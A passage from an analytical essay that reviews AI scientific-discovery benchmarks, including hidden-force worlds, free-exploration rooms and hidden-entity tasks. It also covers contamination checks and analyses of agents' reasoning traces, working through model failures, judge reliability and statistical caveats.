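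The designers also ran a version in which a program chose the particles' starting conditions at random. Both leading models did worse in this version than when they chose the conditions themselves, and the difference was larger for Claude than for GPT-5.5. The open-weight models did about equally well in both versions. Both versions allow the same number of rounds, so extra experiments can't explain the leading models' gain from choosing, as they could in *SciGame*.

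Two of Claude's runs in the world with alternating attraction and repulsion show how much the choice of measurement times matters. The force varies as cos(πt/2), so it reverses every two units of time. In one run, Claude measured over long periods, saw the velocities oscillate, and submitted the right law after four rounds. In the other, it began in much the same way but then measured over shorter and shorter times, and submitted a 1/r force that doesn't change over time. At t = 0.1 the force is still within about 1.2% of its starting strength, so measuring the early motion more closely would only have made the wrong law look better supported.

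### Finding an unseen source

The dark-matter world has 20 visible particles and 10 hidden ones that also exert a pull. The agent controls five probes, which are pulled by the particles but exert no pull themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each tried this world five times, and neither proposed hidden sources in any run. Claude overestimated the pull of the visible particles. GPT-5.5 replaced the missing pull with a spring-like force towards the centre, or assumed that the visible particles had fixed orbits.

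Claude's mistake is easy to make when measuring far from the sources. Suppose a flat world has a visible source at (0, 0) and a hidden one at (3, 4), and each pulls with a strength of 1/r. At 100 units from the origin, their combined pull is within 3% of what the visible source alone would produce if it were twice as strong. A probe released 0.1 units from the visible source would distinguish the two cases, because it would accelerate at about 10 if the source has its true strength and at about 20 if the source is twice as strong. The hidden source would change the probe's acceleration by only about 0.2.

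Once the agent knows the strength of the visible source, it can subtract that source's pull from measurements elsewhere. Two probes released from rest are then enough to find the hidden one:

| Probe's position | Measured acceleration | Pull of the visible source | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (−0.33, 0.25) | (−0.33, 0) | (0, 0.25) |
| (0, 4) | (0.33, −0.25) | (0, −0.25) | (0.33, 0) |

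The leftover pull at the first probe points straight up along the line x = 3, and at the second it points right along y = 4. These lines cross at (3, 4), where no object is visible. The sizes of the pulls, 0.25 and 0.33, also fit a source of strength 1 at that point, which would exert a pull of 1/4 at a distance of 4 and 1/3 at a distance of 3.

With ten hidden sources, the leftover pulls overlap, but an agent could still separate them if the force is proportional to 1/r. If each hidden source has a strength of 1, the average leftover inward pull around a circle of radius R is n/R, where n is the number of hidden sources inside. Sources outside the circle add nothing to this average. An agent could use rings of probes to count the hidden sources in a region, then use smaller rings to locate them. Noise need not prevent this, because the main tests added it only to positions, and a probe's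 velocity just after release gives its acceleration.

In one run, Claude came close to the answer when it measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain, but it attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. A nearby hidden source would also have explained the excess. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) recounts that astronomers could confirm Neptune's existence because Johann Galle had a telescope. The agent can't observe a hidden source directly, so it has to take the unexplained acceleration seriously.

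A similar problem arises in a world with three hidden kinds of particle, whose pulls have strengths of 1, 3 and −2. In all ten runs, the two leading models assigned every particle the same strength. They measured the combined pull from a distance but never released a probe close to an isolated particle, which would have revealed that particle's own strength.

### Failures that weren't about physics

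Some runs failed even though the agent had the right idea. Claude Opus 4.7 classified the 50 runs on public worlds in which it or GPT-5.5 missed the error threshold, and attributed 16 of the failures to code that implemented sound reasoning incorrectly. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the right law but failed on a test particle that falls straight through the source. An exact inverse-square force becomes infinite at the source, so the predicted path depends on how the code softens the force at short range.

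The judge may also have marked down a correct answer. One world's law comes from a fractional Laplacian, a mathematical operator with an adjustable exponent α. Qwen3.5 described an inverse-square force with a constant of about 0.16, which the fitting program adjusted to 0.17, and its predictions were almost perfect. The judge gave it 5 out of 10 for missing the fractional operator. But in a two-dimensional world with α = ½, that operator produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. If this world uses that exponent, Qwen3.5 described the same law in different words.

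A Claude judge might also favour Claude's explanations. The designers point out that the judge preferred GPT-5.5's explanations at three of the four round limits, which makes simple favouritism unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

### LongChang: no assigned task

DiscoverPhysics tells agents to look for an unfamiliar law. LongChang, a benchmark released in October 2026, sets no such goal. Its prompt lists the available actions and tells the model to explore freely and report what it learns. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on it in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*

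The model works in a simulated room with balls and boxes. It can push, throw, hold and release them, wait, or build tools from parts such as rods, hinges and springs. Fourteen scenes each change one physical law, and a fifteenth follows ordinary physics. In the altered scenes, heavier objects may fall more slowly, or every third collision between the red and blue balls may send both upwards.

After up to 100 turns, the model writes a report, which GPT-6.1 Sol judges for correctness and support. A correct report identifies the altered law, the objects it affects, its conditions and any constants the model could have measured. A report is supported if every claim follows from recorded experiments, at the level of certainty the report gives it. Only a report that passes both checks counts as a discovery. The published percentages imply three runs per scene, or 42 runs per model in the altered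 scenes.

| Model | Correct | Supported | Both | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 86 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 7 of its 42 runs, and the other eleven models made none. In one of those seven runs, a constant force drove the red ball north, but any push or throw paused the force for ten seconds. GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball for a collision test when the red ball began to move by itself. It postponed the test, timed the delay and found that pushing the blue ball restarted the delay too. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its planned tests.

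Language models also ignore surprising information in tasks outside science. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) placed solutions where agents would come across them while doing other tasks. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a test involving everyday apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have ignored it because using it looked like cheating, so the low rate may not be purely a failure to notice.

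The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the other models depends heavily on the support check. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 7 runs, only one fewer than GPT-6 Astra, but none of its reports passed this check. A single unsupported claim fails a report, so reports with more claims are more likely to fail. If each claim had a 95% chance of being supported, a report with 5 claims would pass 77% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21%. Claude Opus 5 used more than twice as many turns as GPT-6 Astra, so it may have had more to report.

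Yang and colleagues used no human graders, so the judge's error rate is unknown. The judge and the two models with the highest support rates are all from OpenAI, which may be a coincidence. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models rarely work out the whole law than that GPT-6 Astra is the only one that can.

### False alarms in the ordinary scene

A model that reported strange physics everywhere would sometimes be right, so the ordinary scene is an important control. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it (36.1%) for claiming an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation of normal behaviour. It rejected all three reports from GLM-5.3 and all three from Kimi K3, but none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

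DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a grey floor tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after equal pushes. The ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result. Starting the ball from rest each time would have made the comparison fair.

Three runs per model in a single scene can't establish a model's false-alarm rate. A model that raised a false alarm half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of raising none in three runs.

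### Hints, extra turns and tools

Yang and colleagues changed the conditions for GPT-6 Astra to see what was hurting its performance. The two turn limits come from a separate comparison.

| Condition | Discoveries | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 16.7% | 39 |
| Told to look for altered laws, with a clue | 28.6% | 31 |
| No tool building | 4.8% | 39 |
| 100-turn limit | 16.7% | 42 |
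| 500-turn limit | 14.3% | 41 |

GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 12 runs instead of 7 when given a task and a clue about the scene, and it took fewer turns. This suggests that noticing the anomaly was part of the problem, although with only 42 runs the improvement could be due to chance. Noticing can't have been the only problem, because the model still failed in more than 70% of runs when it knew what kind of thing to look for.

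Many of the failures were incomplete discoveries. In one scene, GPT-6 Astra showed that two red balls attracted each other but didn't establish how the force depended on distance or whether it affected other red balls. In another scene, it ran the test needed to identify the rule. A red ball and a blue ball had collided and changed colour, which could mean either that colliding balls swap colours or that each ball flips to the other colour. GPT-6 Astra then collided two red balls, and both stayed red, which is consistent with a swap but not a flip.

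Tools also seem to help. Without them, GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in only 2 of 42 runs, though the numbers are again small. Tools can provide measurements that are hard to get by hand, such as the tilt of gravity from a pendulum or the load on a platform.

The higher turn limit made no difference because GPT-6 Astra stopped after about 40 turns either way, sometimes with questions unresolved. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether more experiments would help. To find out, researchers would have to keep the model from stopping early. DiscoverPhysics has the same problem to a lesser extent. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted its law after 2 of its 16 rounds. Such failures show how a model behaves when it can decide when to stop, and it might find more if it had to continue.

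### UltraDiscovery: replacing a theory that works

A new entity is harder to propose when the current theory seems to work. In *UltraDiscovery* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent first learns a false theory that predicts every demonstration exactly. According to this theory, each visible object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. The benchmark's world is designed so that the theory then starts to fail.

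The world has 36 visible objects of five kinds, such as printers and signal beacons, and a smaller number of hidden individuals. Objects with the same hidden label belong to one individual, which acts once per unit of time and takes turns among its objects. Two printers on different ships may therefore never run at the same moment, even though nothing visible connects them. At the end of every cycle, scheduled maintenance changes the labels until only nine individuals remain, so only nine of the 36 objects can act at once.

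The agent sees the whole world stall and has to explain why. It can move, wait, read instruments or alter objects, up to a total of 200 actions. At the end, it must predict three instrument readings after an intervention it hasn't seen.

The anomalies in each kind of object can seem to have a separate explanation. For example, the printers could share a power supply, and the beacons could be interfering with each other on a radio channel. Each explanation fits the readings from one kind of object but not the others. The hidden individuals explain all five kinds of anomaly, but an agent has to combine evidence from different parts of the world to find them.

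Li and colleagues made four versions of the world, all with the same underlying laws, to separate two difficulties. The versions differ in whether the agent must think of the hidden labels itself or gets a document that describes them in general terms. They also differ in whether it must collect scattered readings itself or gets transcripts that put related readings side by side.

The eleven models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the document, the models rejected the taught theory in their notes in 46.1% of runs on average, but they did not propose the hidden label in any run.

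When the readings were scattered, providing the document raised the number of interventions per run from 5.0 to 14.8. On average, though, it led to only about one more of the world's 18 findings. The transcripts added about half a finding. Knowing about the hidden labels gave the models more things to test, but they rarely gathered the evidence to confirm them.

Two newer models did better when run in their makers' own agent software. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.6 findings and GPT-6 Astra 7.1, compared with 3.5 for the eleven other models on the same versions of the world. Without the document, Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote the theory using new variables in 5 of 8 runs, which none of the eleven had done. Neither model proposed the hidden label. The improvement could come from either the models or the software, since both differed from those in the main test.

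No system predicted all three final readings within 200 actions, although a scripted solver programmed to look in the right places can gather the evidence in 39. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded once when given 600 actions, the document and the transcripts. These failures are weak evidence about whether models can hypothesize an unseen entity, because models also failed when the document had described it. In a separate check, a model failed even when given all the necessary readings in a single prompt.

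The models' notes are better evidence. A language model checked whether they contained each idea, and its verdicts closely matched those of three experts on a sample. But it could credit only ideas that the models had written down, and all the results come from a single invented world. No volunteers have tried that world, so it may be just as hard for people.

### Is the hidden part what makes these worlds hard?

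DiscoverPhysics has only 22 worlds. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which used three of them, notes that a new random seed changes the measurement noise but not the law. Repeated attempts at a world, such as the one with dark matter, therefore test the same puzzle. The designers keep 11 worlds private, but papers such as *EvoSCM* (2026) describe what is hidden in the 11 public ones, so future models may recall those answers.

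*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) avoids both problems by generating new worlds from private seeds. The agent has a fixed budget for experiments and submits a small program describing the system, including any hidden quantities. The score depends only on how well the program predicts the results of new experiments, so there is no model judge. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24.

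Excluding worlds built as networks, agents succeeded in 71% of attempts at predictable moving systems with nothing hidden, but 23% when at least one quantity was hidden. Ji and colleagues then retested four agents on 18 of the harder worlds, with every hidden quantity measured. The agents succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, up from 8. Most attempts still failed, so those worlds must also have been difficult for other reasons.

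Counting the hidden quantities correctly didn't help much either. Of the nine agents' final programs on the same 18 worlds, 69 had the right number of hidden quantities, and 8 of those succeeded. Of the 93 with the wrong number, 11 succeeded, so the success rate was about 12% in both groups. Agents often found the right number of hidden quantities but not the equations governing them.

However, realising that something is hidden is easier in Unsatz. Agents can see on the price list that they can buy a measurement of a hidden quantity, so they know such quantities may exist. DiscoverPhysics gives no similar hint. A program can also pass in Unsatz with the wrong entities, and 25 of the 230 successful programs had the wrong number of hidden quantities.

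The same check would be useful in DiscoverPhysics. If the designers made the ten dark-matter particles visible and the leading models then passed, the hard part would be realising that the particles exist. If the models still failed, their earlier failures would be much weaker evidence about their ability to infer unseen things.

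## How well scores reflect reasoning and research ability

An agent can pass an Unsatz world while positing the wrong number of hidden quantities, and scores on other benchmarks can be misleading in similar ways. A model may find an answer by a shortcut, or through careless reasoning that would fail on other problems. Even sound reasoning on a benchmark may not carry over to research, where nobody has prepared the question.

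### Answering from the options alone

A simple way to check a multiple-choice test for shortcuts is to show the model only the answer options, without the questions. If the options contain no clues to the answer, the model should do no better than chance. On the 198 four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, random guessing gets 49 or 50 right on average, and it gets 62 or more (31%) only about one time in 40.

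The options in a multiple-choice question can give away the answer. The right one may be the longest, or the only one with plausible units. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, so a model that recognised its style might narrow ten options to four without reading the question. In SDE's retrosynthesis example, a solver could find the answer by picking the odd one out of the four options, without seeing the target molecule.

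A high options-only score can also be a sign of contamination, because a model that has memorised an item may recognise its options. Either way, the score is a better baseline than chance. The table applies the earlier correction for guessing to a four-option test, first with the usual chance baseline of 25% and then with an invented options-only score of 40%.

| Score with the questions | Corrected for blind guessing | Corrected for a 40% options-only score |
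|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 87% | 83% |

Cues in the answer options affect middling scores most. When models score about 90%, as they now do on GPQA, even fairly strong cues would account for only a few points.

### Detecting contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search a model's training data for the benchmark's text. However, outsiders rarely have access to the data, and a search for matching text misses paraphrases. Another method is to give the model the start of an item and ask it to continue. A word-for-word continuation is strong evidence that the model was trained on the item, but failure to reproduce the text proves little, since the model may have memorized only the answer.

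Other methods compare the benchmark with new material, and *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. PaCoST creates a similar counterpart for each item and checks whether the model is significantly more confident on the originals. ConStat compares a model's performance on the benchmark and on a reference benchmark. Both methods depend on the new items being as hard as the old ones.

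Fang and colleagues use three tests of their own on questions about long documents:

- They remove the documents. A model that still answers correctly didn't need them.
- They reword the question without changing its meaning. A model that now fails may have been relying on the original wording.
- They change the question so that the old answer is wrong, for example by asking who was born last instead of first. A model that repeats the old answer is probably recalling it.

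Without any documents, GPT-4o answered 41% of HotpotQA questions, which are based on Wikipedia. When the questions were changed to mean something different, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of them. Neither figure proves contamination in the strict sense, meaning that the model was trained on the benchmark itself, because a model could have learned the same facts from Wikipedia.

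The rewording test is noisy. Qwen3 8B fell from 83% to 50% on one collection, but Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80% on the same questions. Failing any of the three tests is enough to flag an item, so ordinary mistakes raise the number of flagged items. With DeepSeek-R1 as the test model, Fang and colleagues flagged between 61% and 81% of the items in four collections, which probably overstates how many had leaked.

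### Rewriting the key evidence

LastingBench then repairs the flagged items instead of discarding them. DeepSeek-R1 answers the reworded question and explains its reasoning. A search program uses the question, answer and reasoning to find the most relevant passages, and the model tries the question again with only those passages. The search repeats until the passages are enough for the model to answer correctly. A language model then writes several versions of the passages that support a different answer, which in one example is "Mars" instead of "Dubai". The program puts one version back into the document, so a model that answers "Dubai" from memory now gets the question wrong.

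The program chooses among the versions by calculating how well a model predicts the question's wording with and without each new passage. The formula favours the passage that makes the question easiest to predict, which seems closer to a test of how well the passage fits the question. Fang and colleagues instead describe the chosen passage as the one that most contradicts the model's knowledge.

In another, simpler rewrite, a model made up a random new answer. The table shows exact-match scores on HotpotQA for four models, all from 2025 or earlier.

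| Model | No documents | Original documents | Random new answer | LastingBench rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 69% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 72% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 60% | 43% | 33% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26% | 64% | 47% | 41% |

Most of the drop appears with the random answer, which also prevents the model from relying on recall. The further drop of 4 to 10 points may come from stranger passages. Some of the overall drop may also be unrelated to memory, since other passages in a long document can still support the old answer and leave the model with two to choose from. Rewriting the unflagged items in the same way would show how much harder rewriting makes questions that haven't leaked.

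Changing the evidence so that a memorized answer becomes wrong only works if the benchmark item includes evidence. A GPQA question comes with no document, so only the question itself can be changed. An item that supplies measurements is easier to protect from memorization, because new measurements can make the remembered law wrong, as they do in NewtonBench.

### Recent figures for science benchmarks

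The most informative recent figures on science benchmarks come from tests that withhold the evidence. Without it, Zhang and Li's biology agents lost only 12 points, and the models in *SciGame* still met the weak standard on about half of the historical laws. In Huang and colleagues' memory audit, models recalled up to 44% of published formulas without the evidence. On EconCausal, copying the sign reported in a related study works almost as well as the average model.

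These baselines differ so much that a raw score means little without its baseline. The biology agents' 95% with the data is weak evidence of inference, because they reached most of that score without the data. A model that scored 40% on *SciGame*'s altered historical laws would have shown more inference, because no model met even the weak standard on those laws without observations.

### Right answers without scientific reasoning

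Even when shortcuts are removed, a model may reason poorly from the evidence it has. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined traces, which are records of agents at work. They ran three models from 2025 or earlier (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) more than 25,000 times in eight domains.

| Kind of task | Domains | Traces with ignored evidence |
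|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a workflow | Molecular simulation, building surfaces for catalysis studies, predicting material properties with machine learning, operating an atomic force microscope | 82% |
| Planning | Retrosynthesis | 66% |
| Inferring something hidden | Molecules from spectra, ions in a solution, networks of resistors | 60% |

The tasks in the last row are inverse questions. In one, for instance, the agent identifies ions by adding reagents, running flame tests and watching for colour changes, using a limited amount of sample. In the hardest versions, there are 15 or more possible ions, and some react alike.

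In a balanced sample of traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to a conclusion. It drew arrows between related steps and had to support every label and arrow with a quotation. The researchers searched these diagrams for patterns. A hypothesis that leads to a test and then to an update is a sign of good practice, while a result with no arrow to any later step counts as ignored evidence.

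Agents ignored evidence in 68% of all traces. They stated a hypothesis without testing it in 53% and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%. They revised a belief after evidence refuted it in 26%.

The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent ignored any evidence, so the share of evidence ignored could be much smaller. If agents overlooked just 5% of their results at random, about 68% of traces with 22 results would contain at least one oversight. Workflow tasks have the highest rate, perhaps because many of their results are routine, such as a successful file conversion, which a person may not mention again either.

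The 26% figure is also hard to interpret because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. Agents never updated a belief in 71% of traces, so when they did update one, it was nearly always because of contrary evidence. It would be more useful to know how often agents revised a hypothesis that their own results had contradicted.

The labels look fairly reliable. On 25 traces, human experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with Claude 95.7% of the time. But an expert had revised the instructions until Claude's labels matched the expert's own reading, which may have raised the agreement with Claude.

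The agents' results are more direct evidence of weak reasoning. On the hardest spectra and ion tasks, even the best combination of model and agent software scored below 60%. When agents repeated these two kinds of task, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts. An agent with a 55% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

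Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to help with workflows. On the spectra, ion and retrosynthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, which already contained much of the inference.

They conclude that better agent software can't fix these habits. In their statistical analysis, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of software for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple kinds of software, neither of which makes the agent keep a record of evidence for and against each hypothesis. EpiCompass does require such a record, and it improved the NewtonBench scores of all three models tested with it.

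The 41.4% figure also supports the use of ordinary tests. Ríos-García and colleagues measured reasoning ability with 20 to 25 questions per domain, each testing an inference the tasks required. Such questions can therefore predict how an agent will perform, although three models are a small sample.

### What a written trace can miss

A written trace may not show all the reasoning a model did. Language models do a lot of calculation to produce each word, so a model could take a result into account without mentioning it. Since the researchers coded only what the agents wrote, some of the evidence they counted as ignored may have influenced the answer. A model can also write that a test rules out silver and then continue as if silver were still possible.

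This objection is weaker for untested hypotheses. An agent needs a tool to run a flame test, and the trace records every tool it uses, so any new results it collects will appear there. The agent could still check a hypothesis against earlier results without the trace showing it.

Researchers can avoid the problem by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li's biology agents often gave the same answer after the supporting data was removed, which shows, without relying on their traces, that agents sometimes ignore evidence. The same test would work in these eight domains. Ríos-García and colleagues can already replay a run up to a chosen step, so they could reverse the result of one flame test at that step and see whether the agent names a different ion.

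Researchers also disagree about whether the process matters at all. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a result isn't justified if the agent ignored contrary evidence in reaching it. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that philosophers could once treat discovery and human understanding as a single practice, but that discovery may occur without human understanding if AI systems make real discoveries. People do trust instruments they don't understand, but only after the instruments have proved reliable on similar problems. The agents have no such record because their results on spectra and ions were inconsistent, and a new research problem may have few similar ones to test them on.

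### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Benchmark tasks usually come with everything the solver needs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work and concluded that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

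Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to science because it mistook a flaw in its own experiment for a result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that it ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

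Epoch AI tested six models again in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

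The standard for passing is strict. A model that met each of 20 independent criteria 82% of the time would meet all of them in only about 2% of attempts. The choice of tasks also lowers the pass rate, because removing tasks that models can do leaves the ones they fail. Before the October results, for example, Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Much of the work, such as designing graphics, also isn't science. The individual mistakes are therefore better evidence about research ability than the pass rate is.

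### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI now does much more than answer prepared questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems when it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Yet GPT-6 Astra rarely worked out the altered law in LongChang's simulated room, and the strongest agents in *DiscoverPhysics* passed only about half of its worlds.

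These results are compatible because a solver can check a proof while still searching for it. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can verify every step. For example, Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that in November 2026 Anthropic's new model took 30 hours to produce a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, but the same kind of checking works for new results.

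When a checker can verify proofs, a model can solve a problem even if most of its attempts fail. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a valid proof, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will find it. The model can also check intermediate results and build on the valid ones. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and more attempts won't help if the proof needs an idea that the model never generates.

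A hidden law has no such checker. If two candidate laws predict the observations equally well, as the 1.5-power law and the halving rule did at r = 1 and r = 4, a model can't learn which is right by reasoning longer about the same data. It needs a new measurement at a distance where their predictions differ.

An agent's law may fit the data closely only because the agent hasn't yet measured where the law fails. In most simulated worlds the agent can take the measurement that would reveal the failure, but it has to think of doing so within a limited number of experiments. Even experiments that rule out one law can't rule out every alternative the agent hasn't considered.

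Epoch AI's results fit this explanation. In October, models did better on coding and data analysis, where running the code exposes many mistakes, than on designing experiments and interpreting results. No program can determine which of a model's findings matters most, and a model that prefers its own work to better human work is a poor judge of that.

The lack of a checker is probably only part of the explanation. News of a solved problem leaves out the problems that AI tried and failed to solve, which a benchmark counts. Effort also differs, since GPT-6 Astra usually stopped exploring LongChang's room after about 40 turns. The models in UltraDiscovery failed even when a document described the hidden labels, so they also had trouble gathering evidence for an idea they had been given.

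Researchers could measure how much checking matters by letting the agent submit candidate laws during its run in a simulated world and telling it only whether each one is right. If GPT-6 Astra then found most of the laws, its main obstacle would have been distinguishing right laws from wrong ones. If it still failed, it probably never proposed the right laws.
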